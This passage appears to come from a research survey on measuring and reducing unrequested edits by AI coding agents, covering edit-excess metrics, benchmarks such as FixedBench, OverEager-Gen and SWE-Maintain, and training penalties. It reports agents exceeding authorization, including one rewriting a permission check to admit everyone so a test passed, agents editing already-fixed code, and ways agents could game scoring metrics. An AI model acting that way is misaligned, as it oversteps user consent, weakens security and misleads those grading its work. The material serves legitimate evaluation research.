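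The averages don't show how much the models differed. One function had a bug that changing one line would fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Among the models that passed on all five attempts at this function, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its average excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. The excess was largest in repairs to faulty slice bounds, which select part of a list. Models were best at repairing these bugs, so difficulty doesn't explain the excess.

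Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs they could decide, the majority found the repair with less excess by this measure easier to review. But when an annotator inspected 100 repairs with a large excess, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes. A scoring rule based on this measure would have penalized these heavily without good reason. The error would probably be larger in a full repository, which has more places to fix a bug.

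*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) extends the idea to programs with several bugs. A language model adds a bug to one line of a correct program, and the benchmark keeps the altered program only if it fails its tests. The benchmark then combines up to four such bugs in one program. To grade a repair, it tests the fix for each bug separately, with the other bugs replaced by the correct code. Recall is the share of bugs whose fix works, and precision is the share of edited lines that those fixes needed.

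Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but edits ten lines. If each fix needs two of those lines, recall is 2/2 = 1 and precision is (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4. The benchmark allows up to two extra lines per bug, so a correct fix isn't penalized for taking two lines instead of one.

On 5,751 programs, all nine models had instructions to edit as little as possible. These are five of them:

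| Model | Pass rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

DeepSeek's model had the highest pass rate of the nine and the second-lowest precision. Across all nine, the rank correlation between pass rate and precision is about −0.2, so pass rate is a poor predictor of precision. Newer models with similar pass rates can also differ in precision. On a harder set, which includes files of up to 1,222 lines, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1% with a precision of 77.8%.

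Precision depends heavily on whether the prompt asks for minimal edits. Without that request, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. A benchmark that tells agents extra edits count therefore partly measures how well they follow that instruction, while one that doesn't tell them measures their default habits, which are what most users encounter, since few requests mention the size of the patch. Letting models retry and see test results raised pass rates without improving precision, and the coding agent Claude Code reached a precision of only about 50%.

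*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also provides some evidence that extra edits cause some repairs to fail. Among failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% had fixed every planted bug and failed only because they introduced a new error. In these cases, an edit turned a pass into a failure, which has probability *b* in the formula for Δ.

Planting bugs can't show whether agents gain from extra edits, however, because reverting the bug is always enough to pass. The method also doesn't suit feature requests, which rarely have one minimal solution.

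### Comparing the edited files with a list

In the pilot by Eun and colleagues, each of the 40 tasks had a hidden answer key listing the files that the agent should change. Precision is the share of edited files that are on the list, and recall is the share of listed files that the agent edited. The published counts imply the following totals:

| | Files edited | Expected files among them | Precision | Recall |
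|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 102 | 46 of 108 | 45% | 43% |
| Request and suggested file roles | 96 | 74 of 108 | 77% | 69% |

A second agent suggested the roles from general knowledge of the repository, without the answer key. With these roles, patches that met all the study's requirements rose from 9 to 18, and serious defects fell from 52 to 26. A language model drafted the assessments of the patches and a person corrected them, but nobody ran the repository's full test suite.

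The roles may have done more than show the agent where to look, because extra edits fell from 29 to 9 even in the 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files with and without the roles. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the suggested boundary was too narrow. An answer key with the same fault would penalize a correct patch for editing a necessary file.

File lists are also too coarse to detect many extra edits. The agent that added a `currency` option to `format_price` edited only the correct file, so it would have had perfect file-level precision and recall.

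### Rubrics written by maintainers

A rubric can take the request into account because someone who has read the request decides what to check. FrontierCode is the most developed example. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how the benchmark ranks agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which appeared in June with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and rubrics for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

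A task's scope check can combine three kinds of rule. The first lists which files the agent may change, must not change or must delete. The second limits the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of files. The third uses a language model to check whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function. Other criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as a useful regression test should.

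The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A scope rule can be blocking, so an agent can fix the bug and still score zero for changing too much.

Patches can also fail a rubric over matters of taste. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a follow-up.

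To find errors in a rubric, its writer tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the rubric rejects it. The writer must also produce four solutions of different quality to check that their scores differ. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but they describe it both as a lower rate of accepting wrong patches than SWE-bench Pro and as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks, so it is unclear which errors fell by 81%. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the figure.

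Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, reports on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page that the revised first version of the benchmark also gives a score of zero to runs that looked up a solution online. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a difference in scores may partly reflect the harness.

### Whether thoroughness conflicts with restraint

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those of version 1.1. It also has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. Cognition published these scores for the two versions:

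| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

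In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that a newer model scored 49.1% on version 2.0.

Cognition's definition of thoroughness covers requirements that an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and the existing code. The task implies these changes, so rewarding them doesn't reward unrequested changes. The announcement also says the benchmark measures sensible decisions about scope. In principle, an agent can be thorough and still make sensible decisions about scope.

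Scoring is difficult when people disagree about what a task implies. One of Cognition's examples of thoroughness involves a bug that the prompt describes in one place but that also exists in similar code. The faults in `parse_date` and `parse_time` are such a case. An agent that repairs `parse_date` and only mentions the other fault in its summary scores zero if the rubric requires both fixes, while an agent that repairs both scores zero if the rubric forbids changes outside `parse_date`.

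An agent that can't tell which rule applies will do best by following the more common one. Suppose the rubric requires the second fix in 30% of such tasks, forbids it in 10%, and allows either choice in the rest. An agent that always makes the second fix will fail 10% of the tasks, while one that never makes it will fail 30%. Adding thoroughness criteria without matching scope criteria would therefore push agents towards doing more in doubtful cases, much as wide tests do. The lower scores on version 2.0 can't show whether this has happened, because the tasks also became larger and more varied. To find out, one could grade the same patches with and without the thoroughness criteria and check whether the agents that gain from those criteria also break more scope rules.

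### Turning a measure into a score

The simplest option is to report a measure of extra edits beside the resolve rate. Readers can then decide how much they care about extra edits, and an error in the measure doesn't affect the ranking by resolved tasks. But some readers will look only at the resolve rate. Training also needs a single reward, so a separate number can't directly discourage extra edits there.

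A benchmark can instead multiply an agent's resolve rate by the average necessity precision of its passing patches. This is the same as giving each passing patch its necessity precision as a score and each failed patch zero, then averaging the scores.

| | Resolve rate | Necessity precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 0.79 | 0.632 |
| Agent B | 78% | 0.92 | 0.718 |

Agent A resolves more tasks, but agent B has the higher combined score. B outscores A whenever its necessity precision is above 0.79 × 80/78, or about 0.81, which is only 0.02 higher than A's. Goel and colleagues found that changing the harness alone could move a model's average by 0.016. Multiplying resolve rate by necessity precision can therefore reverse a close ranking for reasons that have little to do with the model. This matters less when resolve rates are far apart. In their DeepSWE results, GPT-6.1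 Sol would still score higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.52 to 0.31, although its necessity precision was lower.

Multiplying also sets a fixed trade-off between failures and extra edits, which may suit nobody. Benchmark makers could soften the penalty by using *r* × *n*ʷ, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Agent A would stay ahead with any weight below about 0.17. To choose the weight, they would have to decide how many unneeded edits are as bad as one failed task, which depends on who reviews the patches and how serious a failure is.

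A gate counts a patch as successful only if it passes the tests and stays within a limit on extra edits. Suppose that 52 of agent A's 80 passing patches contain no unneeded edits, and the other 28 have an average necessity precision of 0.4. Out of 100 points, the agent gets 80 for its resolve rate, 63.2 if each passing patch's score is multiplied by its necessity precision, and 52 with a gate that permits no unneeded edits.

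The choice of limit can greatly change a gate's results. Ke and colleagues' fixₚ gate counts a passing repair only if its edit size is at most *p* times that of the reference fix. When their larger model was trained on correctness alone, 8.5% of its attempts at the Verilog tasks met this standard at *p* = 1 and 23.9% did at *p* = 2. Gates suit clear violations, such as editing a file that the user said to leave alone. For most other extra edits, a small difference in judgement could decide whether a solution gets full credit or none.

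### How agents could game the score

Once a measure affects the score, agents and the companies that train them have a reason to improve the number without editing less. An agent could raise its necessity precision by placing unrequested edits right next to the fix, so that the whole block counts as one needed edit. It could also route the fix through a new helper function that nobody wanted, since removing the helper would break the fix. Measuring edit distance as well would expose both tricks, because the patch would still be long. An agent could lower its line count by putting several statements on one line.

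Penalties on total patch size also discourage agents from writing tests. Most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified were tests, so an agent could shrink its patches most easily by omitting them. Leaving test files out of the measure, as Goel and colleagues did in their main results, removes this incentive. FrontierCode goes further and can require a test that fails on the old code.

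Using the agent's own tests to decide which edits are needed would make some unneeded edits look necessary. If an agent adds an option and a test for it, removing the option makes the test fail, so the option appears necessary. This happens even when nobody is trying to game the measure. Goel and colleagues simulated reverting edits as long as the agent's own tests still passed, which left 617 of 2,717 unneeded edits (22.7%) in place.

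Incomplete fixes are a more serious risk. An agent that leaves an untested caller broken would get a higher necessity precision than one that updates it. The attempt to select the jGenProg patches that changed the least behaviour failed in a similar way, sometimes replacing a correct patch with a partial one. A benchmark that penalizes extra edits therefore needs stronger tests than one that scores only correctness, because the penalty gives agents a new reason to omit anything the tests don't check.

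Agents could respond to a penalty by removing edits more carefully. Goel and colleagues simulated this on 2,344 patches, removing an edit only if the model couldn't justify it and both the agent's tests and the pass-to-pass tests still passed without it. About two thirds of the removed edits were unneeded, and 98.3% of the patches still passed all the task tests.

### Credit for useful extras

One objection to penalizing extra edits is that some are valuable. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 1.9% of the inspected low-precision repairs lost points for fixing real bugs that were already in the supposedly correct programs. An agent that notices a security hole while fixing a date function has also done something useful, even if nobody asked it to look for one.

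Even a useful security fix may not belong in this patch, because the maintainer may want to test it separately, release it sooner or apply it to older versions. An agent can preserve most of the benefit by reporting the vulnerability and offering to fix it. Test-based benchmarks give no credit for such a report, so an agent can only get credit for finding the problem by editing the code. A rubric could award points for reporting a related fault but not for fixing it without permission.

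Regression tests need to be scored differently from other extra edits, since most projects expect one with each fix. A benchmark can credit the test that the fix calls for and leave additional tests unscored. The hardest extra edits to score are those that some maintainers would welcome and others reject. Leaving these out of the score, or letting several reviewers vote on them, would at least avoid training agents to match one person's taste.

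### Training models to edit less

In reinforcement learning, one can add a penalty for extra edits to the reward. The risk is that a model learns to attempt less. Ke and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the penalty only when at least 80% of a model's attempts at a task pass. A failed attempt earns 0. A passing one earns

reward = 1 − β × σ(z),

where *z* is how many standard deviations its edit size lies above the average of the passing attempts, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With β = 0.05, a repair one standard deviation larger than average earns 0.963, and one that is equally far below average earns 0.987. The difference is tiny, but the training compares attempts at the same task with each other. When all of them pass, edit size is the only thing that separates them. The reward needs no reference fix, because it measures each repair against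 the faulty code.

The table compares models trained with this reward and models trained on correctness alone:

| Model and language | Passing repairs, correctness only → with penalty | Passing repairs no larger than the reference, correctness only → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 80.5% → 79.1% | 34.3% → 68.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 89.8% → 91.2% | 47.4% → 81.6% |
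| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 47.9% → 52.6% | 18.6% → 37.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 68.4% → 68.7% | 8.5% → 68.1% |

Repairs became much more compact, and pass rates rose in three of the four cases. But the penalty may have narrowed the range of solutions the smaller model tried. Before training, at least one of its ten attempts passed on 86.5% of Python tasks. That share rose to 88.4% with the correctness reward but fell to 81.1% with the penalty. Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.05 to 0.25 also lowered the larger model's Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

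Zhu and colleagues use a harsher rule. A failed repair earns −0.2, and a passing one earns 0.1 minus its excess, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failure. The rule worked on planted bugs, which always have a tiny fix, and the model trained with it passed more often than one trained on correctness alone. The smaller edits also carried over to real Java bugs from Defects4J. A model with 4 billion parameters changed 35.3 tokens per passing repair, down from 51.9, while its pass rate fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. But on tasks with several reasonable fixes, the same rule could teach a model that a correct but unusual repair is worse than none.

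Training a model on examples of minimal repairs was less reliable. In the same study, a model trained this way repaired 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with new kinds. Its score on a general coding benchmark also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, whereas reinforcement learning with the edit penalty left that score almost unchanged, at 33.2%.

PAFT, a training method from Yang and colleagues, compares the faulty and fixed versions of each program and gives double weight to the parts that stay the same, so the model learns to copy them. The team trained three models on 1,535 such pairs and tested them on Defects4J. Pass rates rose from between 5.8% and 9.7% before training to between 10.1% and 13.0% with PAFT. With ordinary training, two of the models rose to 6.1% and 10.2%, and the third fell to 6.8%. Passing patches had an average edit distance of 69 to 81 characters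 with PAFT and 94 to 110 with ordinary training.

PAFT also includes other changes, such as ordering the examples from small fixes to large ones. In a test on one model that varied only the weight, doubling it raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the edit distance from 111 to 81. Quadrupling it brought the pass rate back to 8.2% and the distance to 107, probably because training put too much emphasis on copying and the model learned less about the repair.

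All three methods used short programs for training, where most of the existing code should stay as it is. A coding agent's patch may need new files, updated callers and a regression test, and a penalty on size could teach the agent to leave them out. The reward that Ke and colleagues designed offers some protection because it compares only attempts that pass. If the hidden tests require a new file, every passing attempt contains one, so no attempt is penalized for adding it. But the hidden tests don't require the agent to write a regression test, so an attempt without one would earn slightly more.

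## Tasks that test whether an agent holds back

All of these scoring rules are designed for tasks that require an edit, and ordinary benchmarks contain only such tasks. Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, so an agent that submits an empty patch always fails. An agent that changes code whenever it receives a bug report is not penalized for doing so, although in real projects the right response is sometimes to leave the code alone.

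### Issues that are already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) test agents on bugs that have already been fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they applied the developer patch as the latest commit and gave the agent the original issue. The agent should leave the code as it is, though it may add tests, comments or documentation. Maintainers often face similar situations. The paper cites a study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

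The agents had a working environment and the project's full history, including the commit with the fix. They still changed code in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. In one Django task, GPT-5.4 mini edited the code that opens a PostgreSQL command line before running a test or looking at the history.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. They ran the same four prompts on ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, to check whether restraint made the agents worse at fixing real bugs:

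| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: fixed code left alone | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs resolved | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed code left alone | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

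Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 to 7 percentage points, so the differences in resolved bugs could be due to chance, but most of the differences in restraint are too large for that. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Restraint improved only when the prompt also allowed them to change nothing.

Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest why. When given only the issue text, it edited code in 70 of the 200 tasks, including 18 where it had already recognized that the bug was fixed. It recognized the fix about equally often with the last two prompts (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but left the code alone far more often when it had permission to. A language model labelled these runs. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 50, but were less reliable on whether an edit had any effect.

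Many of the edits would count as unrequested under almost any definition. By the same labels, 33 of the 70 editing runs contained a change that did nothing. But 61 of the 70 fixed something other than the reported problem, and some of those fixes may have been useful. For example, an agent that finds `parse_date` already repaired and fixes the same fault in `parse_time` would fail the FixedBench task, although reviewers could disagree about that edit. FixedBench also counts a one-line safety check and a rewritten module as the same failure.

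### When the existing fix is wrong

An agent that holds back must also recognize when the code still needs work. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks and applied patches from GPT-5 nano, a weaker model. These patches had failed the task tests, so an agent would be wrong to leave the code alone.

With only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The prompt that had worked best on code that had already been fixed raised these shares to 81.3% and 93.6%. The share of tasks resolved fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Without the faulty patch in place, the models resolved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks.

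When given only the issue text, both models left wrong fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. The comparison is imperfect because the 150 tasks were harder, as the low resolve rates show. Still, it suggests that the agents often held back because they saw an attempted fix, without establishing whether it worked.

### Does training explain the needless edits?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents make needless edits because their reinforcement learning tasks mostly require a change. That description of the training tasks is plausible. For example, *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent trained on tasks with fail-to-pass tests, so an empty patch can't solve them.

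The conclusion is still a conjecture, because FixedBench compares finished models. Testing it would require training one copy of a model with some no-change tasks and another without them. The results also fit other explanations, such as that a bug report implies there is a bug and a model may accept that. If training had taught agents to edit regardless of the circumstances, they should also have edited the faulty patches, but they mostly didn't.

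In a blog post, ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, states the training explanation more firmly, but also reports that restraint correlated with how readily a model objects to nonsensical requests, not with its SWE-bench score. That fits the idea that agents accept the premise of the report. The post describes a different run, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from less popular projects. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of these tasks, and in 77% when the prompt permitted it to change nothing. This increase of 53 percentage points compares with 28 in the paper's run, so both the rate and the effect of the prompt probably depend a lot on the choice of tasks.

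### Actions outside the authorized scope

FixedBench examines only the final patch, so it would miss an agent that deleted a user's files along the way. OverEager-Gen, the benchmark generator that Qu and colleagues built, covers such actions. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action *a* is overeager if

*a* ∉ *A*, and *a* either changes something or reads sensitive data.

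Changes include edits to files, version history and programs that are running. Sensitive data includes login keys and command history. An agent that considers or mentions an unauthorized action without carrying it out does not meet the definition.

The requests are harmless, but each scenario contains traps, which are automatic checks for specific unauthorized actions. In the folder-tidying example, the agent is allowed to delete two junk files, and a trap detects whether it also deleted `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Qu and colleagues compare the files before and after each run, and they also record shell commands and the agent's own log of its tool use to catch actions that leave no mark on the final files.

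They also check that each scenario can distinguish careful agents from careless ones. They script a cautious, a moderate and an overeager run, and accept the scenario only if each bolder run triggers every trap that the more cautious one did, and the overeager run triggers at least one more than the cautious run. This produced 500 scenarios. People rechecked 50 runs, including 25 that the traps had flagged as overeager. They agreed with 19 of the 25 flags and found no overeager runs among the other 25.

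Some traps catch edits to code. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to make a failing test pass. The test reports "unauthorized" because the function that checks permissions rejects everyone. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the function to let everyone in and left a comment saying that an authentication check would go there. Like Kali's deletions, this edit removes protection that the test does not check for. The test then passed, so a grader that ran only this test would accept the edit.

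### What happens when the prompt states the boundary

Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included text stating the limits of the user's consent. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took overeager actions in none of the scenarios with that text and in 13 of them (17.1%) without it. When the text was removed, the rate in the same product rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

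These scenarios were hand-picked, and the general effect may be much smaller. In the 500-scenario benchmark, which varies the wording, files and traps as well as the boundary, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. That difference could easily be due to chance. Results from the small set were also unstable. When the researchers generated the set again, MiniMax M2.7's overeager rate without the boundary was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

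Even so, a benchmark that states the limit, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does by requesting minimal edits, tests whether an agent obeys the limit, not whether it would have inferred it. A benchmark that lists the files an agent may edit could therefore give a good score to an agent that edits unrelated files whenever it has no list.

A single added sentence can change the result. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes projects whose instruction files contradicted their code. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code, it did not rewrite the code in any run. Published measures of scope should therefore include the exact prompt, and benchmarks that word it differently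 will not give comparable rates.

### Differences between agent products

Qu and colleagues also ran the same three models in four products, on the full benchmark:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

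The first three columns of figures show how often each model was overeager. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending only on the product, so a score for a model alone would mean little. OpenHands had the lowest rates and completed the most tasks, which suggests that an agent can hold back without being less useful. Qu and colleagues attribute its low rates to the fact that it asks the user before continuing. But they switched off its confirmation mode for the tests, so the cause is less clear than they suggest.

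OpenHands looks much less restrained in another benchmark. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to complete functions and checked whether they had altered the existing docstring, the description at the top of a function. OpenHands with GPT-5 did so in 59.3% of cases, compared with 2.2% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The two agents used different models, so this doesn't reverse the earlier ranking. It does show that an agent that is careful with a user's files can still be careless with their text.

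### Continuing from the agent's own changes

In most benchmarks, an agent never has to build on its own earlier patches. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which measures how earlier changes affect later tasks. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks each, from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once in code with the developers' earlier patches and once in code with its own. The task, agent and hidden tests are the same both times, so the average difference in results shows the effect of the inherited code.

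One sequence comes from a library that reads patches. The agent first had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. Its code split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to let the library's main class accept strings too. The agent copied the faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code, but it succeeded when it started from the developer's code.

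Across five coding systems, two models and 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they continued from their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The gap grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass:

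| The agent's own earlier code | Pairs of runs | All tests pass, starting from developers' code | All tests pass, starting from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 14.0-point gap comes from code that already failed an earlier test, and most of those failures probably have little to do with unrequested changes. When continuing from their own code, agents solved about 43% of the first tasks on average, so more than half of the second tasks began with a failing test. In 28% of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. SWE-Maintain therefore mainly measures how unfinished or incorrect work affects later tasks.

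### Whether harmless-looking extra code causes trouble later

The last row of the table is more relevant to extra code. When an agent's earlier changes had passed every earlier test, it did about as well starting from its own code as from the developers'. Pan and colleagues estimated the difference at +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1) after excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved. Agents did not do measurably worse when building on patches that had more surplus lines than the developers' patches.

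This suggests that extra code which passes the tests does little to hinder the next agent, at least over three small tasks. But the evidence about surplus lines is thin, with only 36 cases in which an agent failed when it started from its own code and succeeded when it started from the developers'. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in surplus lines could plausibly be anywhere from halving the odds of such a failure to multiplying them by 2.7. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and nobody measured how long a person would need to read the extra code.

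In a similar experiment, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed function bodies from benchmark projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the pass-to-pass tests and still had the original bug, then asked the same agent to fix that bug. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points.

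Common measures of code complexity did not predict these failures, but changes to input checks and error handling did. When the agent's code differed from the human code in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success, rather than only the agent's, were 1.83 times as high. An agent might add a check that rejects a value the old function accepted, or return `None` where the human code raised an error. Such defensive code was also common in the oversized repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined. However, a language model traced only about a fifth of the later failures to these differences, so most remain unexplained.

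The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On the new task alone, without the earlier tests, SWE-Maintain's estimate for sound inherited code is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That interval includes a small loss, like several of those that Patel and colleagues found. Their agents also rewrote whole functions, which creates more chances to change behaviour than a short patch does. They excluded agent-written functions that happened to fix the later bug, which may make agent code look worse than it is.

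Passing tests is thus fairly good evidence that inherited code won't cause the next agent to fail, but some additions may still cause problems. A renamed variable is unlikely to, but a new check on a function's input may if a later task needs input that the check rejects.

### What each benchmark would add to a leaderboard

None of the three designs needs a maintainer to judge each patch, as some rubrics do. Each catches a different kind of excess, and an agent could do well on some of their measures by doing very little:

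| Benchmark | What it would add | What it would miss | How an inactive agent could look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixedBench | How often an agent leaves correct code alone | Extra edits alongside a needed fix | It changes nothing and scores 100% |
| OverEager-Gen | How often an agent exceeds its authority | Excesses for which nobody set a trap | It does nothing, so no trap fires |
| SWE-Maintain | How well an agent works on code it has already changed | Extra code that breaks no test | Its results are equally poor from either starting point, so the gap is zero |

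FixedBench would be the easiest to add, because anyone can make a no-change task from an existing task and its developer patch. Suppose a benchmark contains a share *s* of issues that are already fixed. An agent that leaves a share *a* of those alone and resolves a share *r* of the others scores

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

When none of the tasks are already fixed (*s* = 0), as in ordinary benchmarks, GPT-5.4 mini scores highest (69.0%) with the prompt that tells it to edit. It also made the most needless changes with that prompt. It would score higher with the prompt that permits it to change nothing if more than about 6% of the tasks were already fixed. The exact figure is uncertain because the two prompts' results on real bugs are so close, but even a few no-change tasks could alter which habits a benchmark rewards.

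Including too many tasks whose bugs are already fixed would favour agents that do nothing. If half the tasks were like this, an agent that never edited anything would score 50%, while one that fixed 20% of the real bugs and left 60% of the fixed code alone would score 40%. Benchmark makers could prevent this by including each task both with and without the bug, and giving credit only to agents that handle both versions correctly. A third version, with a faulty fix in place, would catch agents that only check for a recent commit about the issue.

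The equivalent safeguard for OverEager-Gen would be to count only runs that complete the task without triggering a trap. Qu and colleagues report completion separately, so an agent that stops to ask a question every time could score perfectly on their main measure. They also left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which slightly favours an agent that works slowly.

A leaderboard for SWE-Maintain should show how often all the tests pass when an agent continues from its own code. The gap between the two starting points would be misleading on its own, because the system with the smallest gap, 3.1 points, almost never succeeded from either. OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of 15.5 points but the best result on its own code, at 29.0%.

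Longer sequences of tasks can also reveal when an agent did too little but still passed. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code in the project relied on the developer's definitions, and when the agent attempted the third task from its own version, eight of ten tests failed.
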